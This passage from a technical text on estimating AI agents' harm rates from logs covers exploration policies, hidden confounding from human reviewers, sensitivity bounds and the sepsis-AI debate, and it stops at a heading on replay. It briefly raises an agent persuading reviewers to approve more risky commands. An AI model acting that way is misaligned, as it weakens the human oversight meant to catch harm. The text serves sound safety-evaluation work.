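A developer who expects to evaluate future agents can make today's agent explore a little, so that its logs cover more. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which exploration gives the most precise weighted estimates. If nothing is known about the future policy or the outcomes, choosing all actions equally often is the safest design. If both are known, the best logging policy takes each action with probability proportional to

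$$\pi(a\mid h)\,\sqrt{r(h,a)},$$

where $r$ is the probability of the outcome being counted.

A well-chosen logging policy can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from such a policy were as informative as 100,000 from uniform exploration. Douglas and colleagues count desirable outcomes such as clicks, so their best logging policy also gives users better recommendations than the policy under evaluation.

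When the outcome is harm, following the same formula means causing more of it. Suppose a new agent takes a dangerous action 1% of the time, with a 25% chance of harm, and otherwise takes an action with a 0.01% chance of harm. Its harm rate is 0.26%. Under the formula, the logging agent would take the dangerous action about a third of the time, for a harm rate of 8.4%. Reaching the same precision would take a twelfth as many sessions as running the new agent, but would cause 2.7 times as many harms in total.

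Modest exploration also causes harm. Suppose the coding agent that never acts directly after an error starts doing so 5% of the time. Over 20,000 sessions, this causes about 24 additional harms and gives an estimate for the always-direct agent with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Running the always-direct agent itself in about 560 sessions would give the same precision with about 22 additional harms. Exploring with real users' files is therefore hard to justify if the goal is to evaluate a single candidate, although one log could be used to evaluate several.

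A developer can avoid most of this harm by exploring in a sandbox or by trying only reversible actions. The sandbox must respond as the live system would, or the log will gain overlap but lose consistency.

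## Hidden confounding: where it enters AI logs and how to look for it

A log can cover everything a new agent would do and still give the wrong harm rate if something unrecorded influenced both the old agent's actions and their outcomes. Epidemiologists can seldom rule out such a hidden confounder, but AI developers sometimes can because they control the software that chose the actions.

### When a log amounts to an experiment

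Hernán and Robins call an experiment *sequentially randomised* if it assigns treatment at random at every visit, with probabilities that depend only on the patient's recorded history. Sequential exchangeability then holds by design. It also holds for an agent's log if four premises are true.

The agent's probabilities must depend only on its input. Language models meet this requirement because they compute each token's probability from the context (the text and images supplied to them), their weights and the sampling settings. The user's project can affect these probabilities only through the context.

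The log must contain that entire input, including the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results.

The final selection must be random. The software draws each token with a random number generator, whose output is unrelated to whether a folder has a backup.

The logged action must be the one the agent selected, and the log must keep the session however it ended.

If all of this is true, two sessions with the same history can differ in their next action only by chance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) defines the absence of hidden confounding in almost the same way.

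Doctors learn about patients by looking at them and talking to them, but *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* points out that little of this information reaches the database. Other illnesses that complicate a case often go unrecorded too.

Many hidden facts do not bias estimates from an agent's log, just as the unrecorded fragile projects did not bias the g-formula. If half of all repositories have a backup that the agent cannot detect, direct and cautious sessions with the same history will have backups equally often, apart from chance. The log then gives the correct average risk for that mix of repositories.

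*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) shows that a hidden fact that persists through a session can bias many methods even if the old policy ignored it. These methods summarise the history as a current state and so lose earlier clues about the hidden fact. Importance sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the actions' probabilities.

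### How confounding gets back in

According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, even automated policies at technology companies depend on features that nobody logs, and complex software often introduces confounding. For a language-model agent, confounding usually comes from the systems and people around the model.

The simplest case is *missing context*, where the log lacks text that the agent acted on. A privacy filter may delete file contents, or the log may store only a link to a web page that has since changed. Saved propensities supply the denominators of the weights, but the numerators are the new agent's probabilities, which can't be computed without the same text. If the coding log had lost its error messages, an evaluator could still judge the always-direct agent, which ignores errors, but not one that acts directly unless an error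 appears. The developer could compute a candidate's probabilities before redaction, or keep the original text in restricted storage for evaluating later candidates.

*Memory* causes the same problem when an agent carries notes between sessions. A note saying that a customer keeps no backups affects the agent's choices and predicts harm. The log must contain the note as it read when the agent acted, because the agent may have rewritten it since.

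*Routing* matters when a developer runs several models and a program decides which one gets each task. Suppose half of all tasks are risky, and the router sends 80% of the risky tasks and 20% of the safe ones to the larger model. Both models cause harm in 5% of risky tasks and 1% of safe ones. The larger model's logged harm rate is

$$0.8\times5\%+0.2\times1\%=4.2\%,$$

and the smaller model's is 1.8%, although either would cause harm in 3% of sessions if it handled everything. An evaluator can avoid this error by weighting the sessions of both models, each by its own model's propensities, provided that overlap is good. The error appears when someone judges the larger model from its own sessions alone.

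When users choose a model from a menu, they assign tasks to models by a rule that nobody can inspect. They may save the strongest model for the tasks that worry them most. Users also stop sessions when they see something alarming. The logged outcomes are the relevant ones if the new agent will have equally watchful users, because these stops are then part of its environment. If the agent will run unattended, the log is missing the harms that those users prevented.

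*Selective retention* can create an association that didn't exist when the agent acted. Suppose a developer has logs of 10,000 direct and 10,000 cautious sessions, and 1% of each end in harm. To save space, the developer keeps every direct session, every harmful session and a random tenth of the rest. The logs then contain all 10,000 direct sessions but only 1,090 cautious ones, with 100 harmful sessions in each group, so cautious sessions appear to end in harm 9.2% of the time. If the developer recorded the rule, counting each randomly kept session ten times restores the 1%. If customers decided whose sessions to delete, the developer doesn't know the retention probabilities needed for this correction.

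### A reviewer who knows more than the log

Many agents work under human approval. For example, an agent might propose a risky command in 10,000 sessions. Half of the repositories have a backup. The reviewer knows which ones do, but the agent doesn't, and the log doesn't record it. The reviewer lets the command run 80% of the time with a backup and 20% without one. Blocked commands do no harm, and commands that run cause harm in 1% of cases with a backup and 10% without.

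| Repository | Proposed | Ran | Logged harms | Harms if every command ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 5,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 50 |
| No backup | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 140 | 550 |

The evaluator sees only the last row, without its final column. The command ran 5,000 times and caused 140 harms, a rate of 2.8%. If a developer removes the reviewer based on this rate, the harm rate will rise to 5.5%, almost twice as high.

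Weighting by the logged approval rate doesn't help. Half of all proposals ran, so every command that ran gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is 280/10,000, or 2.8% again. The coverage checks all pass because the weights are equal and average 1 over all proposals. The correct weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 with a backup and 1/0.2 = 5 without, which give 50 + 500 = 550 harms. But nobody can assign those weights without knowing which repositories had backups.

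If the reviewer will stay in place, the evaluator can avoid the confounding by treating the agent's *proposal* of the command as the action and the reviewer as part of the environment, like a permission check. The agent knew nothing about backups, so its proposals are unconfounded. They led to harm in 140 of 10,000 cases, so 1.4% is the correct harm rate for a new agent that always proposes this command to the same reviewer.

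The reviewer has to keep behaving the same way, though. If the new agent proposes so many risky commands that a tired reviewer starts to approve 60% of those without a backup, the rate rises from 1.4% to 3.4%. A new agent might also change the reviewer's behavior by justifying its commands more persuasively. If reviewers edit commands, the log must keep both the original and edited versions.

### The AI Clinician

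Researchers in medicine have already argued publicly about policies learned from records with such gaps. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system called the AI Clinician to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 from 128 other hospitals. The records had 48 variables, in four-hour steps.

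Weighted importance sampling scored the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100 where higher scores mean better survival. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. The limitations in the paper's main text cover data quality and differences between the two databases but not hidden confounding.

Six months earlier, three of the same researchers had co-written a paper warning about such evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar learned policy on data from the database used to develop the AI Clinician. Plotting mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses gave the same reassuring U shape, with the fewest deaths where the two agreed. But the plots for a policy of random doses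 and a policy of never treating anybody were also U-shaped. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones given, so the gap between the actual dose and almost any recommendation mainly reflected how sick the patient was.

Importance sampling did little better. One version ranked never treating patients above every other policy, because it kept only patients who had received neither drug, and those patients were less ill to begin with. For the learned policy, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short.

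Critics led by Jeter used the no-drug policy's high score to criticize the AI Clinician. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argued that the estimate for that policy considers only the healthiest patients. They added that a system with the same bias would have recommended no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This fairly answers the charge that the AI Clinician merely learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't validate the score of 84.5. Weighting would have corrected for the untreated patients' better health if the records had been complete and the overlap good. It didn't, and it's impossible to tell from the scores whether missing variables, crude summaries of the patient's state or poor overlap were to blame. Komorowski and colleagues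 also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device that recommends doses directly.

In a simulator, unlike with records alone, an analyst can run the new policy and check the estimate of its performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis simulation by Oberst and Sontag in which standard off-policy evaluation overestimated how well the chosen policy would do, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it. Researchers are still finding possible missing variables in real data. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points to palliative care. If doctors reduce treatment because a patient is dying, low doses will be correlated with death without causing it.

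Much of the field has been slow to discuss these problems. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that most didn't mention positivity, 32% didn't mention exchangeability, and only 9% mentioned all three causal assumptions. Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies that used real patients, 13 relied on the U-shaped plot, and nine of those used no other method of evaluation. Leaving out a variable can change the direction of an estimated effect. Seventeen studies reported results both with and without adjustment for measurements that changed during treatment, and the direction differed in three of them.

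An evaluator can check for incomplete adjustment with a method from stroke research. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 patients and found that a learned policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted from each patient's score the part predicted by their condition on arrival, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Both policies would treat the same patients, so this subtraction can't change the true difference between them. The fall suggests that the first estimate hadn't fully adjusted for severity, although the second score also left out a separate penalty for death. For agents, the evaluator would subtract the risk predicted from the user's request, but this check covers only recorded facts.

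### Negative controls

A *negative control* tests for hidden confounding by checking whether an analysis finds an effect where none can exist. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative-control outcome. The action must have no effect on it, and it must share the hidden confounders of the real outcome. A negative-control exposure is an action or event that can't affect the real outcome but shares its confounders.

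For the reviewer, past data loss is a reasonable negative-control outcome. Suppose 2% of repositories with a backup and 12% of those without one suffered a permanent loss last year. Among commands that the reviewer approved, the past loss rate is

$$0.8\times2\%+0.2\times12\%=4\%,$$

and among blocked commands it is 10%. Today's approval can't have prevented last year's losses, so the reviewer must have acted on something related to them.

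If the developer saved the propensities (the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions), the evaluator can test the agent's own choices more strictly by using them to weight the sessions. The weighted sessions should differ from the whole log only by chance on any fact fixed before the agent acted, such as the age of the project or the type of customer. A difference too large to be sampling error means that some propensities are wrong, someone altered the actions, or sessions are missing.

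Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose repositories with backups are also older and more accident-prone, so that 6% of both kinds suffered a loss last year. Approved and blocked commands would then have the same past loss rate, so the test would find nothing, but the logged harm rate would still be 2.8% instead of 5.5%. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn about such opposing biases. They add that a finite sample can never prove the absence of an association, and that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the outcome of interest. Failing is also ambiguous, because *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* notes that these controls generally don't distinguish one kind of bias from another. Faulty measurement or selective retention could also produce the 4% and 10%.

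### Instruments

An *instrument* is something that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no causes with the outcome. Suppose each proposal goes at random to one of two reviewers. The lenient reviewer approves 90% of commands with a backup and 40% of those without one. The strict reviewer approves 70% of commands with a backup and none of those without one. Together they produce the same log as before.

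| Reviewer | Approved | Harms per proposal | Harms per command run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 65% | 2.45% | 3.8% |
| Strict | 35% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

The lenient reviewer approves 30 more commands per 100 proposals, and these cause 2.1 more harms. Dividing 2.1 by 30 gives a harm rate of 7.0% for the extra commands, and we can calculate this without any information about backups.

However, the true rate for running every command is 5.5%. The 7.0% applies only to commands that the lenient reviewer would approve and the strict one would block, most of which have no backup. Even this reading needs a fourth condition, *monotonicity*, which here means that the strict reviewer never approves a command that the lenient one would block. Hernán and Robins discuss an alternative condition, *homogeneity*, which is roughly that running a command adds the same risk whatever the hidden factor. Homogeneity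 would make the estimate apply to all commands, but it is plainly false here. Logs from a third reviewer who approved everything would give the 5.5% directly.

The other conditions can also fail, for example if a team sends difficult cases to its most experienced reviewer, or if a lenient reviewer warns users to make a copy first. The log can show that reviewers approve different shares of commands, but it can't show that they affect harm only through those decisions.

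An evaluator should also avoid adjusting for an instrument as if it were an ordinary confounder. Hernán and Robins warn that this can make hidden confounding worse. Here, adjusting by averaging the two rates in the last column gives 2.4%, which is further from 5.5% than the unadjusted 2.8%.

### Proximal methods

*Proximal* methods use two imperfect signs of the hidden factor to correct for it. Bots and colleagues describe one version as the double-negative-control approach, because it combines a negative-control outcome with a negative-control exposure. For the reviewer, past data loss can again be the outcome. The exposure could be whether a team backs up its email. Such teams are more likely to back up their code, but an email backup can't restore a repository. Suppose the approved commands look like this:

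| Team | Past loss | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Backs up email | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Doesn't | 6.0% | 4.6% |

If code backups explain both differences, each extra point of past loss goes with 2.7/3.0 = 0.9 points of harm, so

$$\text{harm rate}=-0.8\%+0.9\times\text{past loss rate}.$$

Epidemiologists call this equation a *confounding bridge*. The past loss rate across all proposals, approved and blocked, is 7%. Putting that into the equation gives 5.5%, the correct answer.

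The method needs strong assumptions. Among repositories with the same backup status, email backups must be unrelated to both past losses and harm, and approval must be unrelated to past losses. A suitable bridge must exist, and the negative-control exposure must vary with every hidden factor that matters. If the reviewer also knew which projects were fragile, one yes-or-no sign of each kind would not be enough. Penning de Vries and Groenwold caution that violating the assumptions can have a large effect, and suggest that a range based on weaker assumptions is sometimes better. The correction is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point for 10,000 proposals, compared with 0.2 for the biased estimate of 2.8%. In a long session with many approvals, the evaluator would need suitable signs for each one.

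Developers can go back and find the missing fact, which epidemiologists working with old records often can't do. Rather than check every session, they could ask about backups in all 140 harmful cases and in random samples of the approved and blocked commands, as a *case-control study* compares patients who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. They would learn that 40 of the harmful cases had a backup, along with about 80% of approved commands and 20% of blocked ones, which is enough to recover the 5.5%. This works only for a factor that somebody has thought to ask about. They also have to ask whether the backup existed before the command ran, because people who have just lost their files tend to start making backups.

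## How wrong the answer could be under hidden confounding

A developer who suspects a hidden confounder but can't recover it from any records can still calculate how far it could bias the estimated harm rate. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the developer assumes how strong the confounder might be and computes the range of harm rates consistent with both that assumption and the log. The developer can't estimate the confounder's strength from the log, so the range is only as believable as the assumption.

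### The E-value

Suppose sessions with a direct action end in harm twice as often as sessions with a cautious one. A hidden factor could produce this difference if it was more common in the direct sessions and also made harm more likely. If the factor is $x$ times as common there and multiplies the risk by $y$, it can create an apparent risk ratio of at most $xy/(x+y-1)$. The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017, is the answer when the two strengths are equal. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

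$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.4. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common in direct sessions and also multiplied the risk of harm by 3.4, but not if it were weaker in both respects. A safety evaluator should worry more about the reverse case, in which the log shows equal harm from both actions because a hidden factor of the same strength masks a doubling of the risk.

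The E-value is quick to compute but easy to overinterpret. A hidden factor 2.5 times as common in direct sessions could also explain the doubling if it multiplied the risk by 6, even though 2.5 is well below the E-value of 3.4. The E-value also applies only to a comparison of two actions at one decision, while a developer needs the harm rate of a policy that makes many decisions.

### Limiting the odds at one decision

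The *marginal sensitivity model* works with the weights themselves. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) credits it to Tan in 2006. Let $b(a\mid h)$ be the probability of the logged action as it appears from the log, and $b(a\mid h,u)$ its probability once we also know the hidden factor $u$. The model assumes that knowing $u$ changes the odds of the action by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

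$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{b(a\mid h,u)}{1-b(a\mid h,u)}\Big/\frac{b(a\mid h)}{1-b(a\mid h)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

$\Lambda=1$ means no hidden confounding.

Take the reviewer who knew which repositories had backups. Of 10,000 proposed commands, 5,000 ran and 140 of those caused harm, a rate of 2.8%. The approval probability in the log is 0.5, so the odds are 1. With $\Lambda=4$, the true odds for any one command lie between 1/4 and 4, its approval probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and its correct weight between 1.25 and 5. (This reviewer really did approve 20% and 80%, so 4 is exactly right, but the evaluator has no way to know that.)

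For the worst case, give every harmful command a weight of 5 and every harmless one 1.25, then normalise:

$$\frac{140\times5}{140\times5+4{,}860\times1.25}=10.3\%.$$

Swapping the weights gives 0.7%. The true rate if every command ran, 5.5%, lies between the two.

Neither extreme could actually have happened, though. The commands that ran have to stand in for all 10,000 proposals, so their weights must average 2. In the 10.3% scenario the weights add up to only 6,775, leaving a third of the proposals with nobody to represent them. In the 0.7% scenario they add up to 24,475. If we require an average of 2, and still give the harmful commands the most extreme weight allowed, the bounds become

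$$\frac{140\times1.25}{10{,}000}=1.75\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{140\times5}{10{,}000}=7.0\%.$$

The true harm rate is below the 7.0% bound because the bound is calculated as if every harm happened in repositories where the reviewer rarely said yes, but 40 of the 140 harms happened in repositories with a backup.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, call a bound *sharp* if no tighter one is valid under the same assumptions. The second pair is sharp and the first is not. When harms are rare, the sharp bounds reduce to a multiplication. If $r$ is the harm rate among the commands that ran and $b$ the logged approval probability, they are

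$$r\left[b+\frac{1-b}{\Lambda}\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,\big[\,b+\Lambda(1-b)\,\big].$$

| $\Lambda$ | Without the average-weight rule | Sharp bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.9% to 4.1% | 2.3% to 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% to 5.4% | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% to 8.0% | 1.9% to 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.7% to 10.3% | 1.75% to 7.0% |

These ranges leave out sampling error. With 140 harms, a 95% interval around the last upper bound reaches about 8.1%.

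Agents usually choose among more than two actions. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) bounds each action separately and doesn't require the actions' probabilities to add up to 1. Its bounds stay valid with three or more actions but may be wider than necessary. Hess and colleagues derive sharp bounds for any number of actions, but only for a single decision.

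### When the hidden factor acts at every step

A session's weight is the product of its per-step weights, so errors at each step multiply. With $\Lambda=1.2$ at each of 20 steps, the correct weight could be up to $1.2^{20}\approx38$ times the one the evaluator uses. The factor approaches this limit when the old policy rarely took the logged actions. If the old policy took each action with probability 0.5, the factor per step is at most $0.5+0.5\times1.2=1.1$, or 6.7 over 20 steps, which could still raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.7%.

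*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong et al.) uses a toy example to show that such errors can build up. In a version adapted to the reviewer, half of all repositories are doomed, meaning that their sessions end in harm whatever anyone does. The reviewer partly senses this and approves 45.5% of commands in doomed repositories and 54.5% in sound ones, which corresponds to $\Lambda=1.2$. The new policy runs all 20 commands in a session, so the evaluator looks at sessions in which the reviewer approved all 20. Among these, sound repositories outnumber doomed ones by 38 to 1, so the evaluator estimates a harm rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 50%.

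Namkoong and colleagues conclude that confounding at every decision puts almost any off-policy estimate in doubt. They therefore study a milder case in which the hidden factor affects one known decision. In their example, an unrecorded illness may influence whether doctors give a sepsis patient antibiotics on arrival at hospital, but later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. The hidden factor then affects the weight only once, however long the session.

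$\Gamma$ measures the strength of hidden confounding by comparing the odds of an action under two values of the hidden factor. $\Lambda$ compares the odds under one value with the average, so $\Gamma$ is roughly $\Lambda^2$, as Bruns-Smith points out. For the reviewer, $\Lambda$ is 4 and $\Gamma$ is 16.

One test in a sepsis simulator compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. Giving them was truly better, and the true $\Gamma$ was 5. The paper's bounds supported that conclusion even when allowing for confounding up to $\Gamma=5.6$. A simple bound, which multiplies or divides the weights by $\Gamma$ without requiring them to average correctly, supported it only up to 1.75. In a simulated trial of speech therapies for autistic children, with no actual confounding, the limits were 2.78 for the paper's bounds and 1.32 for the simple one. In another version of that trial,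 with a true $\Gamma$ of 2, ordinary off-policy evaluation picked the wrong therapy, while the paper's bounds showed that confounding alone might explain that therapy's apparent advantage.

These are good results for the averaging requirement, but they are weaker evidence for the one-decision assumption because the simulations were built to satisfy it. The sepsis simulation also stopped after five steps, and Namkoong and colleagues found that poor overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

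The assumption may suit agents better than hospitals. If the developer saved the agent's propensities and its complete input, the agent's choices have $\Lambda=1$. Only the human decisions need a larger $\Lambda$, and a 100-step session in which a reviewer approves one plan has one such decision. In *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, Tan (2023) gives each period its own $\Lambda$, so an evaluator can set $\Lambda=1$ for most periods.

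As the number of approvals per session grows, much less hidden confounding is enough to push the estimate over the acceptable limit. Suppose the estimated harm rate is half that limit and the reviewer approves about half of all commands. With one approval per session, the estimate stays under the limit for any $\Lambda$ up to 3. With ten approvals, each with the same $\Lambda$, it stays under the limit only for $\Lambda$ up to 1.14.

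Tan's bounds apply the average-weight rule at every period and don't restrict how long a hidden factor lasts. Computing such bounds from a finite log is a separate problem. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) characterises sharp bounds for policies that shift the odds of an action over several periods, but describes practical estimators as a remaining technical challenge.

### Assuming a fresh hidden factor each time

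The evaluator can also get narrower bounds by assuming that each step's hidden factors are unrelated to earlier ones and affect later steps only through the recorded state. The evaluator can then find the worst case one step at a time, working backwards, without multiplying errors over whole sessions. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) uses an assumption of this kind for processes that run indefinitely, and Bruns-Smith uses one for sessions of fixed length.

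The bounds can differ greatly between methods. Bruns-Smith compared his bounds with Namkoong and colleagues' in four small simulated environments, with confounding at the first step only. In one, a grid world where higher scores are better, the old policy scored −0.50 and the new one −0.36 without hidden confounding. Bruns-Smith's lower bound for the new policy was −0.41, high enough to show an improvement, while Namkoong and colleagues' was −2.39, too low to show one. Bruns-Smith's method limits $\Lambda$ and Namkoong and colleagues' limits $\Gamma$. When Bruns-Smith set both limits to the same number, which favours Namkoong and colleagues' bounds, those bounds were still unusable in two of the four environments.

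Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, rely on freshness alone and drop $\Lambda$. Their bounds are sharp but can be wide, because they allow a short-lived factor to be arbitrarily strong. For the reviewer's single decision, the range would be 1.4% to 51.4%, because the blocked half of the commands might all have been harmless or all harmful. They recommend the method for temporary factors such as a flare-up of symptoms, and say it isn't meant for lasting ones such as chronic frailty.

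A missing backup is much more like chronic frailty. To see how the assumption affects the result in this case, suppose each session has two proposed commands, and harm is possible only if both run. When both run, harm occurs in 1% of sessions with a backup and 10% of those without one, so the harm rate with no reviewer is still 5.5%. The reviewer decides on each command as before.

| Repository | Sessions | Both commands ran | Harms |
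|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 5,000 | 3,200 | 32 |
| No backup | 5,000 | 200 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,400 | 52 |

The log gives 52/3,400, or 1.5%. Having approved the first command, the reviewer approves the second 68% of the time. If hidden factors are fresh, whatever swayed the first approval is gone by the time harm can occur, so only the second approval can bias the estimate. With $\Lambda=4$, the upper bound is

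$$1.53\%\times(0.68+4\times0.32)=3.0\%,$$

and the true rate is outside it. Raising $\Lambda$ doesn't rescue the method. After a first approval, a missing backup lowers the odds of a second by a factor of 8.5, and even $\Lambda=8.5$ gives an upper bound of only 5.2%. If we follow Tan and let the hidden fact matter at both approvals, $\Lambda=4$ at each gives $1.53\%\times2.5\times1.96=7.5\%$, which does cover the truth.

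Kallus and Zhou say that their condition also permits a hidden fact that stays fixed from the start. But the formal condition requires the new policy to change the time spent in each recorded state by the same factor, whatever the hidden fact is. This requirement fails in the backup example. With the reviewer in place, the recorded state is "a command has just run" at 80% of decisions in repositories with a backup and 20% in the others. Without the reviewer, it is the recorded state at every decision, so the time spent in it grows by a factor of 1.25 in repositories with a backup and 5 in the others.

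Persistent confounding sometimes shows up in the log. In this example, the reviewer approves the second command in 68% of sessions after approving the first, but in only 32% after blocking it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that their version of the assumption is partly testable, because earlier events shouldn't help predict the next state once we know the current state and action. An evaluator who defines the state as the full history can't run this test, because the state already includes all earlier events.

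When a hidden fact stays the same throughout a session, it can sometimes be inferred from the session's log. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, group sessions that seem to share the same hidden fact, evaluate the new policy within each group, and average the results. In a sepsis simulator with the patients' diabetes status hidden, this clearly beat methods that ignored the hidden fact. Their guarantee requires long sessions, and sessions with different hidden facts must behave differently enough to tell apart.

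Developers can often do the same more easily, because their logs identify the repository or the user. Suppose each repository has 20 proposals on record. Repositories with a backup will have about 16 approvals and those without will have about 4, so splitting them at 10 approvals would misclassify fewer than one in 300. Within each group, the reviewer's approvals no longer depend on backups, so averaging the two groups' harm rates gives very nearly 5.5%. This wouldn't work for facts that change between sessions, such as how worried a user is about today's task.

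### Choosing Λ

Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a common way to choose $\Lambda$ by measuring how strongly a recorded factor shifts the choice of action and using that to judge how strongly an unrecorded factor could. In their medical example, smoking has a $\Lambda$ of 1.5, and a researcher who doubts that any unrecorded factor could be twice as influential sets $\Lambda$ to 3.

For an agent log, the evaluator can leave out one recorded factor at a time, such as the type of project, the customer's plan or the presence of an error, and measure how much the odds of each action change when the factor is added back. If a reviewer approves half of all commands but 60% of those on personal scripts, the odds go from 1 to 1.5, so project type has a $\Lambda$ of at least 1.5. The evaluator should do this only for decisions that hidden information could have influenced. The strength of an error message's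 effect on the agent's own choices is weak evidence of what a reviewer knows.

The benchmark can easily be too low. An evaluator who used a benchmark of 1.5 for the reviewer would report an upper bound of 3.5%, well under the true 5.5%. Logs tend to contain what was easy to record, while a reviewer's job is to notice what the agent missed, so the strongest influence on approvals may well be hidden. Several modest hidden facts can also add up to a strong influence. In addition, $\Lambda$ limits the largest shift in any session, whereas a benchmark is usually an average over many sessions. If the reviewer never approves commands that touch one unrecorded kind of file, no finite $\Lambda$ is correct, even if the reviewer's other habits have little effect on approvals.

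Relying on $\Lambda$ alone can also be needlessly pessimistic, because it doesn't measure how much the hidden factor affects outcomes. For example, a reviewer might strongly favour certain customers for reasons unrelated to risk. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit, $\Delta$, on how far the hidden factor can change the odds of what happens next. In the grid world, without this second limit, the conclusion that the new policy was better failed before $\Lambda$ reached 3. With $\Delta=2$, it held for every $\Lambda$ tested, up to 10. A low $\Delta$ would be hard to defend for backups, which change the risk of harm tenfold.

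Randomisation gives firmer guidance on $\Lambda$. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies a job-training programme that randomised eligibility. The random eligibility is an instrument, which gives separate bounds without assuming that the records are complete. The paper examines how large $\Lambda$ must be before the sensitivity bounds become conservative relative to the instrument-based bounds. Randomly assigning reviewers could serve the same purpose for an agent.

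An instrument can also narrow the range directly, as Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) found in numerical experiments in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*. If chance decides which reviewer sees a command, both reviewers face the same mix of repositories, and the true harm rate must lie within both of their ranges. But this holds only if $\Lambda$ is right for each reviewer. For the lenient and strict reviewers of the earlier example, $\Lambda=4$ gives ranges of 2.8% to 7.7% and 0.5% to 2.95%. The narrow overlap, from 2.8% to 2.95%, is wrong because the strict reviewer never approved a command without a backup and so has an infinite $\Lambda$.

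### Reporting the value at which the conclusion fails

Because the choice of $\Lambda$ is so open to argument, an evaluator who reports only a single range could pick a convenient value. Namkoong and colleagues recommend reporting the level of confounding at which the bound crosses a reference point, such as the old policy's performance or a known safety threshold.

Suppose the developer will remove the reviewer if the harm rate stays below 5%. The sharp upper bound in the reviewer example is $1.4\%\times(1+\Lambda)$, which reaches 5% at $\Lambda=2.6$. Using the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the logged harm rate lowers this threshold to $\Lambda=2.1$. Without the average-weight rule, the upper bound reaches 5% at $\Lambda=1.8$, even before allowing for sampling error, so the report should state which kind of bound it uses. It should also state which decisions have a $\Lambda$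 above 1 and whether the hidden factor may persist between them.

Most people who have to approve a release will understand a value of 2.6 more easily when it is translated into the reviewer's approval rates. The conclusion could fail if something missing from the log moved the approval rate from 50% to 28% for some commands, or to 72% for others. The developer can ask the reviewer whether anything has an effect that large. In this case, the reviewer would say that commands without a backup are approved only 20% of the time, which is below the 28%.

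## Regenerating the new policy's responses from logged contexts

In *replay*, an evaluator cuts off a logged conversation just before one of the old agent's responses, has the new agent write that response instead, and grades the result. Epidemiologists can't test a new drug on old patient records, but a language model responds to text, so a complete record of what the old agent saw is enough for the new agent to make its next choice.

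The backward regressions of the g-formula also sample the new agent's next action at each logged history, but they use a fitted model to predict the harm, whereas replay grades what the new agent produces. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, grading fresh responses ranked policies far better than reweighting logs did.

### What replay requires

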